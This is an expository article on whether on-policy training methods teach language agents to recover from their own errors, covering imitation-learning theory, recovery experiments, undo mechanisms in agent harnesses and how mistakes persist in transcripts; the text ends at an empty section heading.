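# Whether on-policy training teaches language agents to recover from their own mistakes

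## Language agents, mistakes and what counts as recovery

A language agent is a large language model that works on a task over several turns, calling tools or issuing commands and reading the results. Agents fix software bugs, operate desktop applications and answer questions using search engines. They also make mistakes. Because each action changes the files, records or objects the agent is working on, an early mistake can spoil everything built on it, and the outcome then depends largely on what the agent does next.

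Developers now often train agents on-policy, meaning on the agent's own attempts instead of an expert's. An agent trained this way encounters its own mistakes during training, so one might expect it to learn to recover from them. This is hard to check using the usual measure, the share of tasks completed, because that share can rise for several reasons unrelated to recovery.

### A household task in seven turns

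*PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete seven-turn episode from ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent acts by typing commands. The task is to clean a spatula and put it on the dining table. The agent first looks around and learns nothing. It then goes to the dining table, finds a spatula there, picks it up, goes to the sink, cleans it, returns to the table and puts it down.

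A turn consists of one response by the agent, the action it commits to, and the observation that follows. On the third turn, the action is to take the spatula, and the observation is a line confirming that the agent now holds it. The model may write pages of reasoning first, but only the action affects the environment, and feedback arrives only between turns. For that reason, *ATOD* (2026), a paper on training such agents, treats the turn as the natural unit of an agent's behaviour. The seven turns together form a trajectory, or rollout. Most experiments cap its length, and this cap is called the interaction budget.

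The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language agent, the policy is the model. The state is whatever the next decision depends on, which includes both the condition of the environment (where the spatula is, whether it is clean) and the transcript so far. Some papers use "state" for only one of these. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the transcript, while *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the full condition of the machine, including databases and files that the agent may never look at. Both parts matter for studying mistakes, because an agent that has overwritten the wrong file may have nothing in its transcript to show it.

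In the spatula episode, nothing goes wrong apart from a wasted first turn. In another ALFWorld episode that He and colleagues describe, the task calls for an egg and the agent picks up a tomato. This is a mistake in the sense that the shortest way to finish the task is now longer than before. It is a mild mistake because the state is recoverable, meaning that some available sequence of actions still completes the task. Here, the agent can put the tomato aside and take the egg. The untrained model put the tomato in the microwave and never found the egg. A version trained with He and colleagues' method set the tomato aside and finished the task.

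### Three ways to train the agent

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce trajectories from an expert, usually a stronger model or a person. In the spatula episode, training raises the probability of the expert's third response given the first two turns, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The loss is the negative sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to the expert's tokens. Developers often discard the expert's failures. Li and colleagues, for example, run software tests on each expert trajectory to decide which to keep for their SFT baseline. If the expert never picks up a tomato by accident, the training data contains no examples of putting one back.

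Outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL) lets the agent attempt the task itself and rewards the whole trajectory by whether it succeeded. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task G times, and each rollout receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the mean reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

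If two of eight rollouts succeed, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the agent's tokens in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failed rollouts less likely, within limits that keep each update small. Every turn in a rollout shares the same advantage, so if the agent grabs the tomato, puts it back and finishes the task, training reinforces both the grabbing and the putting back. When all eight rollouts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that group.

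On-policy distillation (OPD) also starts from the agent's own rollouts, but a second model, the teacher, scores every token that the agent, or student, wrote. In *USA* (2026), a paper on distilling agents across domains, the loss is the sum of log π_student − log π_teacher over those tokens, where each π is that model's probability for the token. The sum leaves out observations because the environment wrote them. If the student gives "tomato" a probability of 0.6 at the crucial point and the teacher gives it 0.02, the difference is about 3.4, which pushes the student strongly away from that word. This feedback is far denser than one reward per trajectory, and *TurnOPD* (2026) stresses that the teacher gives it on histories the student produced. In this basic form, the teacher only scores the student's tokens and does not take over the task.

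Li and colleagues classify the three methods by whose states the model trains on, whose actions it trains on, and how much each action counts.

| Method | States come from | Actions come from | Weight on each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | the expert | the expert | 1 |
| Outcome-based RL | the agent | the agent | the advantage |
| On-policy distillation | the agent | the agent | log π_teacher − log π_student |

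The agent encounters its own mistakes only in the last two rows. That is a reason to hope for recovery, but reaching a state is separate from learning what to do there. The theory of learning to search calls the first roll-in (how the learner gets to a state) and the second roll-out (how the trajectory continues, so that an action can be scored).

### Avoiding, noticing, repairing and starting again

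Computer engineers have long distinguished preventing faults from handling them. Randell, Lee and Treleaven (1978) give fault avoidance, error detection and error recovery separate headings in their survey of reliable computing. Discussions of language agents often conflate these three with one another and with starting the task over.

A policy can become very good at avoiding a mistake, such as picking up the tomato, and still be unable to recover on the rare occasion when it does pick it up.

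Noticing a mistake means registering that something has gone wrong. An agent can do this and still fail to repair the mistake, or repair a mistake it never noticed. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 trajectories in which people had labelled the first mistake. Software-engineering agents overlooked the mistake in their own reasoning 76% of the time but solved 72% of their tasks. Agents working in a computer terminal usually noticed the mistake but solved 19% of theirs. Rahman, Kim and colleagues suggest that failing tests and error traces reveal the software-engineering agents' mistakes to them, while the terminal tasks offer less help of this kind. That is plausible, but the two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback.

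An agent can also acknowledge a mistake without correcting it. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restarted agents from saved states that each contained one error, and in some runs gave them a description of the error and guidance for fixing it. With that help, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b told the user about the error in 61% of its customer-service runs and corrected it in none. Superficial self-correction is text that announces doubt or revision without any improvement in the action or answer. Anyone who measures recovery by counting phrases such as "wait, that was wrong" in a transcript will mistake it for recovery.

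Repairing means undoing the damage or finding a way round it, and an agent can fix an error without finishing the task. In the same study, Llama-3.3-70B with repair guidance corrected 26% of the customer-service errors but did not fulfil the user's request in any of those cases. Conversely, on AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed the task's own check left the original error in place, including cases where a duplicate payment remained. A recovery rate, the share of attempts from a state with a mistake in it that end well, therefore means little unless we know whether "end well" means fixing the error or finishing the task.

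Starting again from scratch abandons the trajectory. It can raise the success rate a great deal without any skill at repair, since an agent that succeeds half the time has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two independent attempts. It also requires resetting the environment, which is usually impossible after a payment has been sent or on a live website. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave an agent up to five retries on desktop tasks it had failed, starting either from the beginning or from an intermediate state, such as the one just before the error. Retrying from any of the intermediate states they chose worked better than a full restart, and the advantage was largest when the agent had few tries. However, the experimenters restored those states themselves, so the result shows the value of getting back to a good state but not whether the agent could get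 there unaided.

Bang and colleagues use the word "recovery" only for restoring an earlier intact state and resuming from it. Randell and Lee's survey covers both backward error recovery, which returns to an earlier state, and forward error recovery, which continues from the damaged one. Both count as recovery in the broad sense, where an agent recovers if it starts from the state its mistake created and either repairs the mistake or still completes the task.

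### Why a higher success rate is not enough

Suppose a task has 20 turns, and at each turn the agent has a 3% chance of making a mistake that will cause the task to fail unless the agent repairs it. An agent that repairs nothing succeeds only if it makes no mistakes, which has probability 0.97²⁰, or about 54%.

If training teaches the agent to repair half of its mistakes, the chance of an unrepaired mistake falls from 3% to 1.5% per turn, and success over 20 turns rises from 54% to 0.985²⁰, about 74%. Halving the number of mistakes without teaching any repair has the same effect. In general, if the chance of a mistake is m per turn and the agent repairs a share r of its mistakes, the success rate is (1 − m(1 − r))²⁰, which depends only on the product m(1 − r). A mistake rate of 2% with a quarter of mistakes repaired therefore also gives 74%. The rise from 54% to 74% alone doesn't show whether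 the agent makes fewer mistakes, repairs more of them, or both.

The example simplifies by treating turns as independent and assuming that repairs take no turns, though a real repair uses up part of the interaction budget. Rahman and colleagues found that a software agent's next step is wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Some of that gap may come from hard tasks, which produce errors throughout, and some from one error causing the next. To the extent that errors do cause further errors, the ambiguity gets worse, because avoiding the first mistake and repairing it promptly both prevent the mistakes that would have followed.

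Results from real agents also give reason for caution. Hu and colleagues report that Kimi-K3, a strong open-weight model, solves 66.9% of the tasks in one desktop benchmark from a clean start but notices at most 18.5% of the errors when it takes over its own failed runs. Those runs come from longer workflows built from the benchmark's tasks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the extra length alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

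### Starting both policies from the same mistake

Comparing success rates before and after training on only the trajectories that contain a mistake does not show whether an agent has become better at recovery, because training changes which mistakes it makes. Suppose half of the old policy's mistakes are easy to repair and half are hard, and it repairs 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. If training teaches it only to avoid the hard ones, it will repair 80% of the mistakes it still makes without having become better at repair. *StateAlign* (2026), on reinforcement learning for tool-using agents, reduces this problem by comparing methods at 333 positions in the tasks where every method ran into an error at least once. Each policy still reaches those positions with its own history and its own error, so some of the problem remains.

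The better test starts the old and new policies from the same mistake. An experimenter replays the actions from a recorded trajectory in a fresh copy of the environment, up to and including the mistake, and checks that the resulting state matches the record. The old policy continues from that state, and the new policy continues from an identical copy. Both get the recorded transcript as their history, the same number of remaining turns, and several tries, since their actions are partly random. The difference between their recovery rates, averaged over many such states, cannot come from the new policy making fewer mistakes beforehand. He and colleagues use this procedure in ALFWorld, Dokme and colleagues use a version of it to compare different models, and *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models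 before and after RL.

A positive result may not show recovery, because a policy that has become better at everything will also do better after a mistake. It helps to run the same comparison from states without a mistake, as Zhu and colleagues do when they score individual actions. If the gain is much larger after mistakes than elsewhere, better recovery is the more likely explanation. Dokme and colleagues include a related control in which the software corrects the error and the agent only has to finish the task.

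The choice of mistakes also matters. Many recovery benchmarks insert faults, for instance by making a function fail, and the agent then reads an error message. Agents' own mistakes often produce no such message. Dokme and colleagues describe an agent that turns on roaming for the wrong phone line and receives a success message. A policy that has learned to react to error messages could do well on the inserted faults and still not correct a mistake like this.

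## Compounding errors and when a mistake can be undone

Supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations gives an agent no examples of what to do after mistakes the expert never made. The resulting mismatch between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use is called covariate shift. A new hospital scanner can cause this shift for a medical image classifier, but an agent causes it through its own actions. A wrong action leads to an unfamiliar state, where the agent is more likely to make another mistake.

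Researchers in imitation learning, which studies how to learn behaviour from an expert, have worked out how much damage compounding errors can do and when training on the states the learner itself reaches limits that damage. The answer depends heavily on whether mistakes can be undone.

### Why the loss can grow with the square of the task length

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound for behaviour cloning, the field's name for supervised fine-tuning on expert trajectories. Let H be the number of turns, and suppose each turn receives a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 for each second a simulated car spends off the road. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the turns of the expert's trajectories. If the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action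 in the same state, the bound follows in three steps.

1. Run the expert and the cloned policy side by side. Until they first disagree, they are in the same states, so the chance that the first disagreement comes at turn t is at most the policy's error rate at turn t on the expert's states.
2. Add these chances over all H turns. The policy disagrees with the expert at some point with probability at most Hε.
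3. After the first disagreement, the training guarantees nothing. At worst, the policy pays 1 on every remaining turn, which is at most H in total.

The extra cost compared with the expert is therefore at most H × Hε = H²ε. With H = 50 turns and an error rate of ε = 1%, this bound is 25 out of a possible 50.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to problems where the error from cloning does grow quadratically, so this isn't just a loose estimate. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, explain that the chance that the policy has already gone wrong rises in proportion to the turn number, so summing that chance over H turns gives a total proportional to H².

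Recovery matters at the third step. A policy that always got back on course within three turns would incur a loss of at most 3 each time it went off course, however long the task is. Cloning does not guarantee this because the expert's trajectories never go off course.

### Labels on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that supplies the missing examples. It first trains a policy on expert trajectories. It then runs that policy, records the states it visits, and asks the expert which action it would take in each. It adds these labelled states to the dataset, retrains on the whole dataset, and repeats. If the policy picks up the tomato, the expert's label for the next state might be to put it down.

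To bound the loss, let ε now be the rate at which the policy disagrees with the expert on the policy's own states. Consider a series of hybrids that follow the policy for the first t turns and then hand over to the expert. The hybrid is the expert when t = 0 and the policy when t = H. Two neighbouring hybrids both reach turn t by following the policy, then one takes the policy's action and the other takes the expert's, and the expert finishes both trajectories. Their performance differs only if the two actions differ, and the gap is then the loss from one wrong action followed by expert play.

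A task is μ-recoverable if, from any state, taking one wrong action and then following the expert adds at most μ to the loss. Suppose the policy replaces the expert one turn at a time over H turns. Each replacement adds at most μ times the chance that the two disagree at that turn. If that chance averages ε, the policy's total loss relative to the expert is at most μHε.

Ross and colleagues note that μ stays small if the expert can return to its usual states within a few turns. In the worst case, μ is as large as H, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. They also show that DAgger finds a policy that satisfies the bound, up to a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to μH. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected, so DAgger is limited by how well the model can learn the expert's responses.

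Under this definition, a small μ means that the expert could still finish the task after the mistake. Whether the trained agent could do so depends on how well it has learned the expert's responses to such states.

### When the only reward comes at the end

Most language agents receive a single reward, 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. This changes the third step of the cloning argument, because a deviation can reduce the total reward by at most 1, instead of by 1 per turn. The loss is at most Hε from cloning and at most μHε from DAgger, where μ is at most 1. The cloning bound is therefore linear in H instead of quadratic, and differs from the DAgger bound only by the factor μ.

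With H = 50 and ε = 0.01, cloning can lower the success rate by up to 0.5. DAgger can lower it by up to 0.05 if μ = 0.1, and by up to 0.5 if μ = 1. When μ = 0.1, any single wrong action lowers an expert's chance of success by at most 10 percentage points, for example from 90% to 80%, whereas μ = 1 means that some action can turn certain success into certain failure.

This comparison uses the same ε for both methods, although the two error rates refer to different states. The expert's states are orderly, while the learner's may include half-edited files and confusing error messages, where the right action is harder to learn. If the error rate were 1% on the expert's states but 5% on the learner's, the DAgger bound with μ = 0.1 would be 0.25, still better than 0.5. With μ = 0.5, the bound would exceed 1 and be uninformative.

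The definition of μ is also strict. *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that it requires every suboptimal action to do little damage, a condition that often fails when some actions are risky. A cap on turns makes it stricter still, because a wrong action on the last turn can make the whole task fail even if it would have been harmless earlier. Under the literal definition, μ is close to 1 for almost any agent task with such a cap.

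The worst-case bound in the proof by Ross and colleagues comes from a more useful, exact equation: the policy's loss is the sum, over turns, of the average loss added by its actual deviations. The bound replaces each added loss with its maximum. Suppose 95% of an agent's mistakes each add 0.02 to the loss, and the other 5% are irreversible and each add 1. The average mistake then adds 0.069, so with H = 50 and ε = 0.01 the loss is about 0.035, far below the worst case of 0.5. Almost three quarters of that loss comes from the irreversible mistakes. An experimenter could estimate how much each mistake adds by replaying trajectories and letting an expert continue from just before and just after it.

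Liu and colleagues let the expert take control when the learner's next action would cause more harm than a chosen threshold allows. The learner then gets a label for the dangerous state without carrying out the action. This teaches the learner to avoid such mistakes, which is all it can usefully learn when they can't be undone.

### Whether cloning is as bad as the bound suggests

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra challenged the belief that imitation from fixed expert trajectories must suffer from long horizons. They studied cloning with log loss, which is the usual loss for SFT. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, restate the main theorem for deterministic experts. With N expert trajectories, a class of B candidate policies and a total reward between 0 and R, the loss is at most about

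R × log B / N,

leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors. The number of turns does not appear. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 trajectories and R = 1, the expression comes to about 0.014, whether a task takes 10 turns or 500.

The result follows from treating each trajectory as a single example. Log loss adds up over the whole trajectory and penalises a policy heavily for giving any expert action a very low probability. Minimising it therefore limits the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in the trajectory to about log B / N. This is consistent with the earlier bound of Hε because a longer trajectory contains more labelled actions. For a fixed number of trajectories, the error rate per turn, ε, falls roughly as 1/H, so Hε stays the same.

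The bound can still depend on the horizon through R and log B. If each turn carries its own reward, R can be as large as H. If the policy must learn a separate rule for every turn, log B also grows with H. With S possible states and a separate choice of action for each state at each turn, log B is proportional to SH, so when R equals H the bound is proportional to SH²/N. Rajaraman and colleagues report that no algorithm can beat this rate in general, even one that can query the expert during training. A language model uses the same weights on every turn, which makes it more plausible that log B does not grow with H, although counting candidate policies is a crude way to describe a neural network.

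The theorem also requires realizability, meaning that the class of policies includes the expert. This is doubtful when a small model imitates a much larger one, or a person who has information the model lacks. The learner will then leave the expert's path no matter how many demonstrations it receives. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) examines what structure a problem needs to keep errors from compounding quadratically even then. Interaction helps here because it shows which of the unavoidable mistakes are serious. The guarantee is also weaker for stochastic experts, which include language models that sample their responses. For these, Foster, Block and Misra obtain a bound that generally shrinks as 1/√N, so halving the loss takes about four times as many trajectories.

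Li and Zhang show that interaction can help even with a realizable, deterministic expert if one counts labelled states instead of labelled trajectories. Their algorithm runs the current policy, asks the expert to label one random state from the rollout, and updates the policy. After N such labels, the loss is at most about μH × log B / N. If a label on the learner's state costs C times as much as one recorded action from an expert demonstration, the interactive method has the better guarantee for the same total spending when C is well below R/μ. With a single final reward, labels could be up to about ten times as expensive before the method loses its advantage at μ = 0.1, but it has no advantage at μ = 1.

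Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated robots that learn to move, in 1,000-step episodes. On several robots, the interactive method matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier tasks. The experts were neural networks that could label any state. When a language model is the expert, each label takes one more query, so C may well be low.

The log-loss theorem shows that a policy cloned with enough data will rarely leave the expert's path, but it implies nothing about what the policy does after leaving.

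A learner that is given the environment's dynamics can also recover by planning a route back to states where the expert's action is known. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the loss of such a learner can grow as H^1.5 instead of H². Pretrained language models can predict many of the effects of their commands, including how version control restores a file, so bounds that assume no knowledge of the dynamics are probably too pessimistic for them.

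### Mistakes that stay in the environment

The harm a mistake does depends on the tools available to the agent as well as on the mistake. Deleting a file does little harm if a recent backup exists and the agent can restore it. Without a backup, the same command may end the task. A payment to the wrong person is harder to undo because someone else may have to agree to the reversal. Better undo tools can therefore help an agent recover from more mistakes without any change to the model.

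In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for evidence of how well eight kinds of recovery mechanism work in 50 systems: 26 coding harnesses, 12 persistent agent runtimes and 12 research prototypes. A harness is the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. Hapuarachchi graded at most one report of real use for each combination of system and mechanism. Of the 128 reports, 19 describe a full recovery, 54 describe a partial one, 45 describe a failure and 10 are unclear.

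Mechanisms that restore an earlier state did worst. Resuming from a checkpoint fully recovered the run in 1 of 27 reports, and rollback did so in 1 of 15. One user of the coding tool Aider ran its undo command to reverse a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work. In another tool, Kilo Code, the revert function undid the main agent's edits but left those of its sub-agents. Logs did better, with 7 full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because people could use them to find out what had happened and repair it themselves.

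These figures are not failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users is GitHub issues, which people mostly file when something breaks. The reports also concern the software around the agent and the people operating it, so they do not measure how well any model recovers. They do suggest that experimenters who restore a saved state cleanly before each trial work under better conditions than many users do.

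Undoing an effect outside the user's computer requires a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment. Hapuarachchi found no harness or persistent runtime that offers this for effects an agent has already committed, although three research prototypes had tested it on benchmarks. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that compensation works only if a suitable reversing action exists and the earlier state can be reconstructed, and neither is true of a truly irreversible effect. Restoring a checkpoint can make things worse. If the agent's memory returns to a point before a payment that has already gone through, the agent may pay again.

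A complete snapshot can also be hard to use because restoring it discards everything done since. Suppose an agent books the wrong hotel and then arranges three meetings nearby. Restoring the snapshot from before the booking would discard the meetings, while changing only the hotel could leave the meetings in the wrong part of town. *DART* (2026), which develops a recovery method for tool-using agents, concludes that saved checkpoints are necessary but not sufficient in such cases. The system also needs a rule for deciding which rollbacks are compatible with the later work it keeps.

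Some harnesses try to prevent damage by asking the user for approval. Hapuarachchi counts 7 full recoveries and 9 failures among 22 reports of human approval or interruption. In one failure, a Gemini CLI user chose to always allow commands while a package installation was stuck, and the agent then ran a command that deleted files across the user's home folders. Training the agent to recover would have helped little after the files were deleted.

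### Mistakes that stay in the transcript

A language agent's earlier mistakes also stay in its input, whereas a person steering a car back onto the road has no such record to work from. After an error, the transcript contains the wrong action, often with the reasoning that led to it, and the model chooses its next action by continuing that text.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the effect with a deliberately easy task. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. On each turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. They score each update relative to the model's own previous total, so an earlier error does not count again. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on.

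To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct history, the largest models remained almost perfect, so the length of the transcript was not their main problem. Accuracy fell steadily as the proportion of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and found larger models just as susceptible to it. Their explanation is that a model trained to predict likely text will continue an error-filled history with more errors.

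Versions of the Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. But their earlier reasoning was also missing from the transcript, so the experiment does not show which difference was responsible. Their reasoning did not refer to their previous answers. Ignoring past answers is safe in this task because a model can add up the numbers again, but an agent that has overwritten a file needs to take that action into account.

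Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (a set of research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop), and 48% on ALFWorld. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective. An agent may also repeat itself because it lacks a better idea, and the annotations cannot rule this out.

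In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), Gumaan studied one form of the problem, repeating a failed tool call, in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan showed each model a failed call and its error message, then measured the probability that it would choose the same call from four candidate actions. That probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. Gumaan also replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that 83% of the increase came from having the text of the call in the transcript. This means the models were copying the call, and the error message did little to prevent this.

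Deleting the failed call and trying again produced the most repetition of any approach Gumaan tested, because a model that always picks its most likely action will do the same thing when it sees the same input. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. These models are far smaller than those in most current agents, and Gumaan constructed the errors by altering correct calls, so the size of the effect may differ in those agents.

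A transcript can also contain useful experience. *When to Intervene?* (2026) followed agents that had already recovered from one error without help. They recovered from 56.8% of their later errors, and from 76.0% of later errors of the same type as the first. The agents may have reused a repair that worked. Some types of error may also be easier to repair, and the errors that agents recovered from first are more likely to be of those types.

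These effects complicate the definition of recoverability, which assumes that the expert is as capable as usual when it takes over from the learner's state. For a language agent, that state includes the transcript. If the expert is also a language model, a long record of the learner's errors may make it perform worse. A mistake could then be hard for the expert to recover from even if its effects on the environment are easy to repair.

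### When the transcript and the environment disagree

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether removing errors from an agent's transcript reduces later errors. Pakhomov and colleagues edited the transcript while controlling what was true in the environment. They began with 319 saved states from a benchmark in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each square. In every state, the agent had already entered a wrong value. Another model then took over, and they measured how many of the next few unfinished squares it got right.

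This share was 51% with an uninformative note and 66% with a note of the same length that truthfully identified the error and gave the correct value. In another version, the transcript was rewritten so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value in the first place, while the grid still held the wrong one. The share then fell from 50% with the unedited transcript to 44%, even though the transcript now showed the correct value. The comparison does not show that truthfulness alone caused the difference, because the note, unlike the rewrite, came as a message from the user.

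In a second experiment, on AppWorld, Pakhomov and colleagues varied the environment as well as the transcript. They stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, then either kept or undid the change and set the confirmation message in the transcript to report success or failure. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 went on to complete.

| State of the database | Transcript reports failure | Transcript reports success |
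|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 45% | 28% |
| Change present | 38% | 49% |

In both rows, the models did better when the transcript was accurate. A false report of success probably led them to skip work that still needed doing, and a false report of failure probably led them to repeat work or try to work around a problem that did not exist.

The experimenters had to create the mismatch on AppWorld, but it arose without intervention in the grid task. Among 1,074 runs that the original agents had declared finished, 393 ended with a wrong value that the agent's transcript recorded as successfully set. The confirmation was accurate only in that the value had been saved, so the agent would have had to check the value again to discover the mistake.

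## Roll-in and roll-out: which states are visited and how actions are scored

DAgger collects the expert's action in states the learner reached by its own mistakes, but it does not measure how much worse any other action would have been. Learning to search, a family of algorithms from natural-language processing, measures this by trying several actions from the same state and comparing the outcomes. The outcomes depend on which policy finishes each attempt, so the choice of that policy affects whether training rewards actions that correct a mistake.

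### Trying each action and finishing the task

Learning to search began as a method for structured prediction, where a program builds an output with many interdependent parts, such as a part-of-speech tag for every word in a sentence. The program picks one tag at a time, and each pick is an action. The state is the sentence with the tags chosen so far. Training repeats four steps.

1. Roll in: one policy acts from the start for some number of turns and reaches a state.
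2. Try each action available in that state.
3. Roll out: after each action, a policy (the same one or another) finishes the trajectory, and the algorithm records the final loss.
4. Train the learner to choose actions with a low cost, where the cost of an action is its final loss minus the final loss of the best action.

The cost of action a is c(a) = ℓ(a) − min ℓ(a′), where ℓ(a) is the final loss after action a and the minimum is over all the actions tried. If three actions end in losses of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, their costs are 0.2, 0 and 0.8.

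A tagger chooses among a few dozen tags, but a language agent can write any command, so training can try only a sample of them. Each attempt needs its own copy of the environment, starting from the same state. With four candidate actions at each of 20 turns, one task takes 80 roll-outs.

*Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé III, Langford and Marcu, 2009) introduced SEARN, an early algorithm of this kind. SEARN starts with a policy that can see the correct answers to the training examples, and in each round it uses the current policy for both roll-in and roll-out. It then trains a classifier on the costs and forms a new policy that, at each decision, uses the classifier with a small probability β and the old policy otherwise. The initial policy's share shrinks over the rounds, and SEARN removes it at the end. Early roll-outs therefore come from a policy that nearly always finishes well,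 and later ones come increasingly from the learner.

The mixing has to be slow for the theory to hold. *Unsupervised Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009) gives a version of the guarantee with β = 1/T³ for T decisions, which can take 2T³ ln T rounds, or about 4,600 for ten decisions. The guarantee is that the learner ends up not much worse than the initial policy, provided the classification problems are easy. A common shortcut is to use the initial policy for all roll-outs. Daumé III and colleagues report that on easy problems this works about as well as averaging many roll-outs of the current policy, and usually better than using a single one, which is noisy.

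### Why agreement with the expert is not enough

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate the need for costs with a learner driving a car near a cliff edge. DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert's advice is to go straight, which is very easy to imitate.

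Suppose one policy stays on the road for 100 turns and disagrees with the expert on five of them, harmlessly. Another drives off a cliff on the first turn and agrees with the expert on the other 99. On the states each policy visits, the first has an error rate of 5% and the second has an error rate of 1%. The DAgger bound uses μ to account for how much harm a mistake can do, but the training counts every disagreement equally.

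Ross and Bagnell's algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), does take the cost into account. The learner drives until a randomly chosen step and tries an action, then the expert takes over until the end. Driving off the cliff gets a high cost because even the expert cannot recover from it, while a slight drift within the lane gets a cost near zero. AggreVaTe adds these costs to its dataset and trains the learner to choose the actions after which the expert would do best.

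Scoring actions by expert roll-outs looks well suited to teaching recovery, because in a state that contains a mistake, the lowest-cost actions are those that leave the expert best able to finish. However, the expert may be able to do things the learner cannot. Ross and Bagnell give a second driving example, with a short, narrow road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert handles the narrow road easily, so its roll-outs favour that route. AggreVaTe may then teach the learner to take the narrow road even if no policy the learner can represent can drive it, in which case the learner will eventually fall off.

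AggreVaTe also needs many trajectories, because each one gives a score for only one action, whereas DAgger gets a label at every turn. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and then refining with AggreVaTe. They also describe the reverse scheme, in which the starting states come from an expert or another chosen source and the learner completes the trajectory. This scheme's guarantee is strongest when the starting states match the ones a good policy visits. A good policy rarely visits states that contain mistakes, so these starting states would give the learner little practice at recovering from them.

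### The combinations compared

Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) examined which roll-in and roll-out policies work together in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*. They call the guide the reference policy because it may be an expert or quite poor. In the results below, "learned" means the current learner, and a mixture roll-out uses a weighted coin flip to decide whether the reference or the learner finishes the whole trajectory.

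| Roll-in | Reference roll-out | Mixture roll-out | Learned roll-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Learned | Not locally optimal | Good | Reinforcement learning |

"Inconsistent" means that the learner can do perfectly on its training examples and still perform badly in use. Chang and colleagues prove this with a two-decision task. In a version with the egg and the tomato from ALFWorld, the agent first takes one or the other. If it takes the tomato, it can then either swap it for the egg, which completes the task, or microwave it, which ruins the task. The reference always takes the egg, but it would make the swap if it held the tomato.

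When the reference does both the roll-in and the roll-out, the learner trains at the start and in the state after taking the egg. Taking the tomato at the start appears to carry no penalty, because the reference then makes the swap and finishes the task. The learner may therefore take the tomato, even though it has never trained on what to do next.

Letting the learner do the roll-outs can show that taking the tomato leads to a worse outcome, but this doesn't help a learner that cannot tell the two objects apart, and it will pick up the tomato half the time. If the reference does the roll-in, the learner still never trains in the state that follows, because the trajectory leaves the reference's path only to test one action, and everything after that action is roll-out. If the learner does the roll-in, it sometimes reaches a later decision holding the tomato, tries both actions there and finds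 that the swap is better.

Experiments do not always support the case against reference roll-in. In *Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation*, Welleck, Brantley and colleagues (2019) trained models to write sentences in a flexible word order. Rolling in with a reference that had access to the correct sentence gave the best results in their preliminary experiments, and they note that earlier studies had often found the same. They attribute this to noise from the states an untrained learner reaches, which outweighs the benefit of realistic states when the model is powerful enough to imitate the reference almost perfectly. This fits the result that cloning with log loss can work well when the learner can match the expert. Agents that cannot match their teacher so closely have more to gain from training on their own states.

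### What a mixture of roll-outs guarantees

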